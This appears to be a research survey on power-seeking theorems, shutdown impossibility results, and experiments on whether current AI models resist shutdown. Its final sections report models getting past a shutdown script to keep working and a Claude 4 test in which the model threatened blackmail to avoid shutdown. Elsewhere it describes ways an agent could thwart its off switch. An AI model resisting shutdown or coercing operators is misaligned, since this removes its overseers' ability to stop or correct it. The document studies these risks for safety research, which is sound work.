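A small example environment has a starting state and four others, called off, A, B and C. At the start, the agent can either comply with shutdown, which moves it to off for good, or disable the switch, which moves it to A. From A, B or C it can stay put or move to either of the other two, but it can never return to the start.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe a policy by its visit distribution, which adds up how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted:

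f = E[e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …]

Here e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. To get the policy's value, multiply each state's visits by its reward and add up the results. With γ = 0.9, complying produces 1 visit to the start and 9 to off, while disabling the switch and settling in B produces 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to A and 8.1 to B. If off has a reward of 3, A of 1 and B of 4, complying is worth 27 and settling in B is worth 33.3. (The start's reward can be ignored, since the agent collects it either way.)

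Now suppose the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, but nobody knows which state gets which. There are 24 ways to assign them. If γ is above 2/3, the agent complies only when off has the highest reward, which happens in 6 of the 24, and disables the switch in the other 18. If γ is close to 0, only the next state's reward matters, so the agent compares off with A and complies in 12 of the 24.

The permutations of a reward function make up its orbit. In the theorems, saying that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions essentially means that, in every orbit, at least as many permutations favour it as favour the alternative. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, and every permutation has equal weight. Turner and colleagues also permute probability distributions over reward functions, for cases where the reward function is uncertain.

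They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and the average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, off has a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single state, and A has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three rewards.

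One of the two main theorems holds for any discount factor. It compares two actions that lead to parts of the environment the agent can't reach in any other way. Suppose the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set of visit distributions into part of the larger. Then the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. For most distributions of reward functions, it also leads to at least as much power on average, provided the agent can't return to its current state after the action with fewer options. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger set, obtained by swapping the rewards of the matching states.

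Under the other theorem, agents that maximize their average reward in the long run tend to end up in the larger of two sets of states or cycles where they could stay forever. This theorem requires much less symmetry in the environment. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state, so the theorem implies that these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

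Optimality does not by definition imply power-seeking. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the action leading to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. They also warn that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. In practice, they add, some permutations of a reward function are more likely than others because designers try to choose a good one.

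### Six ways to be switched off

A simple change to the small environment makes the count favour compliance. Suppose that complying no longer leads to a single off state, but instead lets the agent choose one of six harmless states, in each of which it counts a different breed of sheep forever. There are now nine states where the agent could stay forever. A patient agent chooses the one with the highest reward, which is a sheep-counting state in 6 of 9 cases. The share of permutations that favour compliance rises from 25% to about 67%, although nothing an operator would care about has changed.

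This is a small version of an objection that the philosopher David Thorstad raises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. With six such states and the same distribution of rewards as before, each has a power of 6/7, or about 0.86. That is more than A's 0.75, so going to Dreamland would count as seeking power.

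Thorstad sees two possible replies and a problem with each. A defender of the theorems can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then offering them one would be an easy way to remove the danger. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them similarly. That is surely right, but then the number of states is no longer a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

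Permuting rewards between groups of similar states partly solves this problem. If the six sheep-counting states always share a reward, there are again four things to rank, and a quarter of the rankings favour compliance. But the modeller has to choose the groups. If A, B and C are also grouped together because they are much alike from the agent's point of view, there are only two things to rank, and half of the rankings favour compliance. The result therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, which the proof takes as given.

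### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Real agents are rarely optimal. A critic raised this with Turner early on, arguing that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need unlimited computing power and that it resembles a cheat sheet more than a skill. Turner replied that optimal agents are a simplified case from which researchers can work toward realistic ones, but later told the critic that thinking about optimal policies at all had been misguided and that not listening had been a serious error.

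Turner also came to think that the paper on optimal policies is a strong example of the mistake of treating the training reward as what a trained policy tries to get, and has since added disclaimers to it. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with a utility function of their own, but applying them to trained networks requires evidence that those networks are such agents.

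*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It considers any procedure that takes parameters, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if a permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such permutations, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then every orbit (the set of all permutations of one setting) has at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and the utilities 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these outcomes in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible assignments, and a fruit is best in the other four.

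Many procedures meet this condition, including maximizing utility and picking an outcome completely at random. A procedure that always makes the same choice doesn't. For trained agents, retargetability is a property of the whole training process, so it depends on what the process can teach. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever reward it gets for the items it collects, so nobody can retarget it to the other rooms. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword farther away, and swapping their rewards changes which one it fetches. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since developers want methods that can teach many different tasks.

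This is an improvement because a researcher can test for retargetability by repeatedly training agents with permuted rewards and checking whether their behaviour changes to match. But the result still depends on what we count. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it goes down the ladder, which is one of five possible moves. If we count over moves, at least four times as many settings favour a fatal move as favour the safe one, but if we count over the situations the player could reach later, most settings favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli mention both counts and regard retargetability over final outcomes as more worrying and more useful. That judgment about real agents is reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem.

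### Goals that fit the training data

Developers don't pick reward functions at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar therefore count only training-compatible goals, which are those for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns a goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" were both compatible. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

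The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so permuting them turns one training-compatible goal into another. Suppose a goal favours shutdown. Swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can revisit indefinitely gives a goal that favours carrying on. With n such states and little enough discounting, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit (a set of goals related by these permutations) favour avoiding shutdown. For three states, that is at least three quarters. If training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, the probability that the agent's goal favours avoiding shutdown is also at least n/(n + 1).

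In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that is off keeps collecting the off state's reward forever, but here it collects the reward for shutdown only once. With rewards of 1 to 4 and γ = 0.9, shutdown in the small environment is therefore worth at most 3.6, while carrying on is worth at least 25.2, so none of the 24 permutations favours shutdown. If 5 is subtracted from every reward, all 24 favour it, because one negative reward is better than a negative reward at every step. Krakovna and Kramar rule this out by assuming that no reward is negative. This assumption is essential but hard to check, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour in training if the agent can never affect how long an episode lasts there.

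The proof also has two small gaps of the kind a proof checker would expose. First, if shutdown and every other reachable state have a reward of exactly 0, swapping rewards changes nothing, so the goal can still favour shutdown. Second, the new states must be unreachable from the training states, as well as the reverse. Otherwise, giving a new state a high reward could make the agent's behaviour in training suboptimal, and the permuted goal would no longer be compatible. Requiring positive rewards and no route in either direction closes both gaps.

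The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is much harder to defend. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of finding somebody's pet albino snake unattended. You have probably never been in this situation, but you would leave the snake alone because you know what theft is. An agent with a random compatible goal would be no more likely to leave the snake than to steal it, and even less likely to leave it if there were more options, such as using it to scare children. Thorstad argues that trained networks don't work like this because they learn features that carry over to new situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

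CoinRun supports Thorstad on this point. In the new levels, the agent wrongly ran to the end, but doing so was closely related to what training had rewarded. If its goal had been picked at random from those compatible with training, it would have been just as likely to head for any other spot. Turner made a similar point about a network trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese can be anywhere, most reward functions compatible with that training involve neither cheese nor the corner, yet the network went after both, as Turner had predicted.

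The reply on the paper's behalf was that the equal-likelihood assumption is meant to predict only that staying on is useful for most of the goals the agent might have learned, not where the mouse will go. A liking for cheese could be one of those goals. The paper was also about standard reinforcement learning, not language models. This is a fair defence of the general idea, but if the assumption wrongly predicts the mouse's behaviour, the n/(n + 1) figure loses its support and the case for expecting shutdown avoidance is again informal.

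### Whose values are being permuted?

Thorstad objects generally to arguments from permutations because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose I value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a person who would rob her, but it doesn't show that I could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to my options produces many more permutations that favor crime, but it doesn't make me any more dangerous.

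A natural reply is that the permutations represent our ignorance. We don't know before training exactly which goal an agent will end up with, so it makes sense to ask what most of the possible goals would lead to. Thorstad answers that these goals are far from equally likely, because training favours sensible values.

The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose that n permutations favour avoiding shutdown for each one that favours compliance, but that each compliant permutation is up to k times as likely as any of the others. The probability of avoiding shutdown is then at least n/(n + k). With n = 1,000 and k = 10, it is still above 99%. This bound is useful if k stays fixed as the number of options grows. In Thorstad's example, k grows along with n because someone with decent values rejects each new crime as readily as the last. I think trained networks are probably more like Thorstad's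 example than like a random draw, but how much more is an empirical question.

Another objection is that the theorems prove the wrong conclusion. The argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that money is useful for nearly everyone's goals, but few people would rob a bank for it. And power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only the ability to achieve goals, which even an agent that wants to save the whales would want. These points are correct, and they limit what the theorems can support. Still, an agent that resists shutdown is a serious problem for its operators even if it doesn't seek to disempower humanity.

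The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also doubts that power-seeking follows from so little. Gallow considers agents with randomly chosen desires and finds that they are biased toward certain choices but not guaranteed to make them. One bias is toward choices that leave more choices open later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. But *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Gallow as concluding that we "should not give better than even odds" to such an agent promoting its own survival. Thorstad reports Gallow's further argument that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

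### A partial defence without reward functions

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), the most careful defence of instrumental convergence, uses finite decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. In each tree, the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility and can assign any utilities to the outcomes, so there are no rewards at each step and no discount factor. At each point in the tree, there is a set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about.

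Tarsney's "random agent" has a utility function drawn from a distribution with three properties. Permuting the outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. A kind of power is strictly convergent if any such agent is more likely than not to choose more of it over less.

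In the simplest definition, one position is more powerful than another if the agent could bring about every lottery available in the other, and more. Power in this sense is strictly convergent, because extra options can't hurt an agent and agents with some utility functions benefit from them. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose the larger set, and would accept some risk to get it.

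These results can look trivial. Gallow had already complained that power is bound to be useful if you define it as being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that the results still cover some familiar cases. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing, survival offers every option that death does, and usually more. Free information likewise removes no options, because the agent can ignore it.

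I think defining power by inclusion also avoids the problem with Dreamland, because it depends on what the agent can bring about and not on how many labels the outcomes have. But it assumes that an agent that avoids shutdown can still get every outcome it could have got by shutting down. That assumption fails if the agent cares about having obeyed an order to shut down, because it will regard "disobeyed and then did nothing" as a different outcome from "obeyed". The theorem then doesn't apply.

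Real choices rarely involve strict inclusion, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also allows permutations, so that a position is at least as powerful as another if its options include a relabelled copy of the other's. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, and strictly more likely if the copy lies in the interior of the larger set.

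Even so, many pairs of positions can't be ranked, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank them all and still be convergent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any outcome it likes and gets one of the other nine at random. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/12. Consider two agents:

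| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one outcome out | Expected utility of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with nine outcomes (utility 1) and not the tenth (utility 0) | 1 | 11/12 |
| Happy with one outcome (utility 1) and none of the others (utility 0) | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the best outcome. Predicting which position a random agent would choose requires knowing which type is more common, so instrumental convergence does not predict the choice in situations like this.

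Power-seeking theorems become predictive when an agent has a chance at nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any utility function ranks having such power above almost any alternative, so most expected utility maximizers would have reason to seek it, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. If AI systems instead operate among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks, and the theorems are much less useful for predicting what the systems will do.

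Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. If friends are ordering pizza and each would accept whatever the others suggest, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't defer. Tarsney also notes that an agent could dislike seeking power, in which case it wouldn't be guaranteed to seek it.

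### What researchers could test now

Researchers can test several of these assumptions experimentally. To test retargetability, they could fine-tune many copies of a small language model in a simulated environment, permuting which outcomes earn a high score, and check whether the copies' choices follow the scores. This would show what the training method can produce, though many of the permuted rewards would be ones no developer would use.

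The equal-likelihood assumption implies a more specific prediction, that compliance with shutdown should fall as the number of alternatives grows. To test this, a researcher could train many copies with the same reward but different random starting weights, put them in an unfamiliar situation where they can shut down, and vary the number of alternatives. A companion experiment, based on Dreamland, would offer some copies one way of shutting down and others six equivalent ways. If compliance stays the same, counting states is a poor guide to what these networks do. Experiments on whether current models resist shutdown test the conclusion directly, without relying on any theorem.

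To apply Tarsney's result about survival to a model, researchers need to know whether the model treats obeying a shutdown order as equivalent to disobeying it and then doing nothing. They could offer it both options and see whether it consistently chooses one.

Testing whether a network has a goal at all is much harder. Any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives every state the same reward, so finding a reward function that fits doesn't show that the network has a goal. A proposed goal is informative only if it is fairly simple and predicts what the network does in situations that weren't used to choose it. Methods for finding goals inside networks might eventually provide better evidence.

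Researchers can't yet sample the goals of future systems, because the training methods for those systems don't exist, and experiments on today's networks are only a guide to what those goals will be. They also can't yet safely give a capable system a real chance at near-absolute power, the case where Tarsney's results predict the most. They can simulate such a chance, but a model that recognizes the simulation may behave differently when the chance is real.

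## Shutdown impossibility theorems

The power-seeking theorems concern agents whose goals nobody chose. In related work on shutdown, the designer chooses the agent's preferences, and the question is whether any preferences would make an agent do useful work without interfering with its off switch. The best-known theorems here are impossibility results, which show that nothing in a stated class has certain properties together. They don't rule out a shutdownable agent, but they limit what such an agent could be like.

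### A button and two utility functions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed the problem for an expected utility maximizer with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that would make the agent corrigible, so that it accepts shutdown and doesn't try to prevent or cause it. They list five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
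2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. An obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The reward is hard to choose. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and a 50% chance of a press. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average, so the agent would disable the button even if doing so reduced its utility by 1, because it would still get 9. If shutting down is worth 16, a press gives the agent more utility than carrying on, so it might do something harmful to provoke one.

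A reward of exactly 10 works here, but the right number changes whenever the agent's prospects do. Soares and colleagues therefore adapt utility indifference, an idea that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had described for an AI whose keeper holds a detonator. After a press, the agent gets its shutdown utility plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

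U_N is the normal utility and U_S is the utility for shutting down properly. The agent now expects the same total utility whether or not somebody presses the button, so it has no incentive to change the chance of a press. It pursues its normal goal until somebody presses the button, and then it shuts down.

The other requirements fail because the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey shutdown commands takes slightly longer. It won't spend the extra time, no matter how bad it would be for the machines to keep running after a shutdown.

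In the same paper's coin-toss example, the agent's normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. Heads would then be the only case without a press, so building the arm is worth 10 and the agent builds it. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that presses the button on heads. The agent therefore has incentives both to cause and to prevent its own shutdown.

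Soares and colleagues think a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. They worry more about the machines. An agent that acts exactly like a maximizer of its normal utility until the shutdown button is pressed can't also make sacrifices to preserve its shutdown behaviour, so the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. These objections apply to one proposal, though, and Soares and colleagues say only that perhaps no simple combination of the two utilities works.

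### The First Theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves something more general, without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. The agent has three options, which are to leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These change the probability of a press and nothing else, and the agent shuts down immediately after a press. The lotteries are over whole futures, with the agent's own probabilities. The theorem has six conditions:

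- **Menu-independence:** whether the agent ranks X at least as high as Y doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Transitivity:** if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Monotonicity:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.
- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:** if it is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
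- **Backward induction:** it predicts what would happen at the next step after each action, and judges the actions by the lotteries that result.
- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation:** it doesn't care in itself whether it tried to interfere with the button.

The theorem is that such an agent reliably tries to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers the future without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the future with one.

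Take a research agent that will have found 5 facts if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down now, and that prefers to find more. By backward induction, it faces three lotteries:

| Action | Chance of ending with 2 facts | Chance of ending with 5 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 90% |
| Leave | 50% | 50% |
| Cause | 90% | 10% |

Five facts after tampering with the button is a different future from five facts after leaving it alone. Indifference to manipulation makes the two futures equally good, the condition on shifted probabilities extends this to whole lotteries, and transitivity lets us substitute one lottery for the other. The lotteries then differ only in the chance of the better result, so by monotonicity the agent prefers a 90% chance to a 50% chance, and a 50% chance to a 10% chance. By menu-independence, adding a third option doesn't change these preferences. Thornley also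 assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one, so this agent always picks Prevent. The proof uses no utilities, so this holds however slightly the agent prefers five facts to two.

The theorem is false if monotonicity is stated with "at least as good as" instead of "better than", as it is in Thorstad's summary. One counterexample is an agent that ranks certain survival first, certain shutdown last and all gambles between them as equally good. It meets the weaker condition and the other five, but has no preference among the three actions in the table. Thorstad's objections, discussed below, don't depend on the difference, but anyone who copied that summary into Lean would be trying to prove a false statement.

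### Why a useful agent would care about the button

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between being on and being off. The Second and Third Theorems give reasons to think that a useful agent will have such a preference. Both also assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of completeness, under which an agent with no preference between two lotteries must be exactly indifferent between them.

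The Second Theorem is that if an agent with complete, transitive and menu-independent preferences lacks a preference between X and Y, then it ranks Y below everything it prefers to X and above everything it considers worse than X. The proof uses completeness to show that the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and transitivity to show that Y therefore compares with every other option the same way X does.

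Suppose the research agent's run can be short or long, and the agent can find between 0 and 5 facts in either. For a given length, it prefers to find more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a short run with 4 to the long run with 2. It can therefore be indifferent between each long run and at most one short run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, so it has a preference in at least 30.

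The Third Theorem drops the assumption that interfering with the button is free. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for a history with utility i now and j later, and ≻ for "better, according to the agent". A patient agent will sometimes give up an amount e now for a large enough gain later, but won't take an extra e now at too high a later cost:

⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, j⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

If its preferences are also complete, transitive and menu-independent, and depend only on the utilities and the time of shutdown, then at least one of these holds:

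- ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so it would give up e now to avoid a later shutdown.
- ⟨i, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it would give up e now to bring one about.

The proof compares ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩. Completeness means the agent ranks one at least as high as the other, and transitivity then gives the corresponding line. More patient agents need smaller values of k and l, so they will make larger sacrifices.

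In Thornley's example, an agent prefers 101 facts at the second step to 50 at the first, and regards a step with no facts as no better than being off. It will then give up the 50 facts to stay on for the 101. The theorem covers only which histories the agent prefers. It is natural to infer that the agent would also use real resources to influence the button, but the theorem does not prove this.

### Which condition to give up

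For each condition in the theorems, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent that violates it, and whether violating it would keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. An agent without backward induction can't think one step ahead. Armstrong's correction violates menu-independence, but it introduces the problems with arms and machines. An impatient agent would give up less to influence the button, but it would also get less done.

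A seemingly more promising approach is to train an agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Besides tampering with the button itself, a capable agent could mislead or threaten its operators, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Developers can penalize the tricks they think of, but they can't currently tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion to interference or only a list of forbidden tricks. They also can't tell whether the aversion would hold if the agent had an unusually good opportunity to interfere.

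Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead relaxes a requirement and proposes an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If the agent learns to escape human control, it will shut itself down. It might also manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson consider this manipulation a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues do.

Thornley chooses to give up completeness. Someone who can't rank two very different job offers may still be unable to rank them after one salary goes up by $100. If they had been indifferent, the extra money would have decided it. An agent can likewise be unable to rank trajectories (full histories of states and actions) of different lengths. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent would prefer 5 facts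 to 4 in a run of a given length, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts each contains.

Completeness isn't a condition of the First Theorem, so this agent can meet all six conditions and still lack the preference that would make it interfere. It might interfere anyway, because an agent with no preference among the three actions might pick any of them. The argument therefore requires interference to have some downside for the agent. Thornley proves that same-length preferences, together with other conditions, imply a principle he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent never gives up anything it values to change when it shuts down. More exactly, if two lotteries give some chance to each of the same lengths, and one is better given at least one length and at least as good given every length, the agent reliably chooses that one.

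For example, an AI writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of being shut down early, when the brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, when it would score 9. The AI can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but doing so lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximizes expected score would do it. An agent that meets Neutrality+ would not, because the brief would score lower at either shutdown time.

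### Training networks to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training such agents, called DReST. The agent goes through a series of identical-looking runs, and the reward for run number r is

λ^(n − (r − 1)/k) · c/m

Here c is the score, m is the best possible score for a run of the chosen length, n is the number of earlier runs with that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one twice. On the third run, the best possible score earns a reward of 0.9 if the run is long and about 1.11 if it is short. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then score as high as possible for that length.

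Two measures show whether this works. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the fraction of the best possible score that the agent gets for its chosen length, on average, Σ Pr(l) · E[c | l]/m(l).

The first agents learned to be both neutral and useful in gridworlds, where they moved around a small grid and collected coins. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended this to neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't trained on. With two standard training algorithms, the agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 on Neutrality, while agents trained with ordinary reward scored 0. They scored 0.74 on Usefulness with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for ordinary reward. The researchers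 hadn't expected Usefulness to rise, and suspect that random choices keep the agents from overfitting.

They also reported near-perfect Neutrality in a language model, but had to correct their language-model results in October 2026. Some of those results had come from the order in which the questions listed the options. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* randomizes the order and uses four larger models, which pick a shutdown time and a quality of work in written scenarios. Usefulness is at least 0.99 for all four. A separate test has questions like the one about the legal brief, where delaying shutdown always raises the expected score and always lowers the score at each shutdown time:

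| Model | Neutrality after DReST | Pays to delay shutdown, ordinary reward | Pays to delay shutdown, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.76 | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.65 | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 | 94% | 75% |

Cullen and colleagues take the drop as support for the theory, and their control questions suggest that it isn't just noise. The trained models still almost always change the shutdown time when doing so improves the work at each length, and they mostly decline to change it when doing so also lowers the expected score.

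The theorem, however, implies that a network meeting its conditions never pays to delay shutdown. The Neutrality estimate would give even a perfectly even split only about 0.90, so gpt-oss-20b, at 0.88, is almost as neutral as the test can show. Yet the model pays to delay shutdown three times out of four. Either one of the theorem's other conditions fails for this network, or what it learned from choices between certain outcomes doesn't carry over to choices between lotteries.

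Same-length preferences don't solve the subagent problem either. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that such an agent would create subagents if this looked worthwhile for every length. The paper argues in defence that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't use extra resources to hide what it was doing.

### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof of the First Theorem, but doubts that the theorem describes an agent that people have asked to stop. A dog that picks up something disgusting in the street would rather eat it than drop it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference depends on the request, and Thornley's model doesn't include requests.

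A shutdown request could change what the agent believes. If its operators want it off, continuing to run may well lead to something terrible, so the agent may now prefer shutdown. All six conditions can still hold, and the theorem then implies that the agent will help bring about the shutdown. The off-switch game uses the same idea. A request could also change how much the agent values a history. An agent that respects people's wishes isn't indifferent to manipulating the button after a request, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. Tarsney's result about survival doesn't apply to it either.

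Both replies assume that the agent cares about what people want. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximizes people's inner satisfaction and so learns which drugs work best, but would still resist people who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging them. Thorstad is concerned with shutdowns that would avert an existential catastrophe, and thinks that ignoring an emphatic warning of one would take far more indifference than not always doing what people want. Thorstad says that anyone who expects agents to be that indifferent should argue for it separately. That seems right about the theorem, which doesn't address how much trained networks will care.

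The two replies also have different implications for how an agent behaves before anyone makes a request. An agent that treats requests as useful evidence has no reason to avoid hearing them, but one that merely dislikes disobeying may prefer that nobody makes any, and could cut off communication so that it never disobeys anyone.

Thorstad's last objection is that neutrality can make an agent less useful. In a gridworld where pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, an ordinary agent extends it and collects both coins. A neutral agent extends it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. It still gets a perfect Usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with agents whose games were equally long. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that this measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be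 useful in that sense too, because the time of shutdown is usually uncertain in deployment, and a neutral agent would then do what is best for every length rather than choose one at random. This answers part of the objection, but the agent would still refuse to make a small sacrifice for a much longer and more productive run. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how much usefulness is lost overall but haven't yet done so.

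### Do current models resist shutdown?

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the best-known experiment. By Thorstad's account, the researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

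How often models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When models were told to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time, o3 2% and Grok 4 72%. Explaining that they should comply even if shutdown interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%, but telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, then clarified the instructions further. They told three leading models to comply by requesting problems as usual, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model after a wipe. That explanation would give a model that wanted to survive little reason to stop resisting, so the original behaviour looks more like confusion over conflicting instructions than a preference for staying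 on.

An Anthropic test is closer to Thornley's Prevent option. Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

For more realistic tasks, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, insert a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and see how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature that shows whether the request is genuine. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. On Terminal-Bench 2, the researchers also made the same requests without a signature check and, separately, planted fake ones in files that the model read:

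| Model | Doesn't comply, with check | Doesn't comply, no check | Obeys a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

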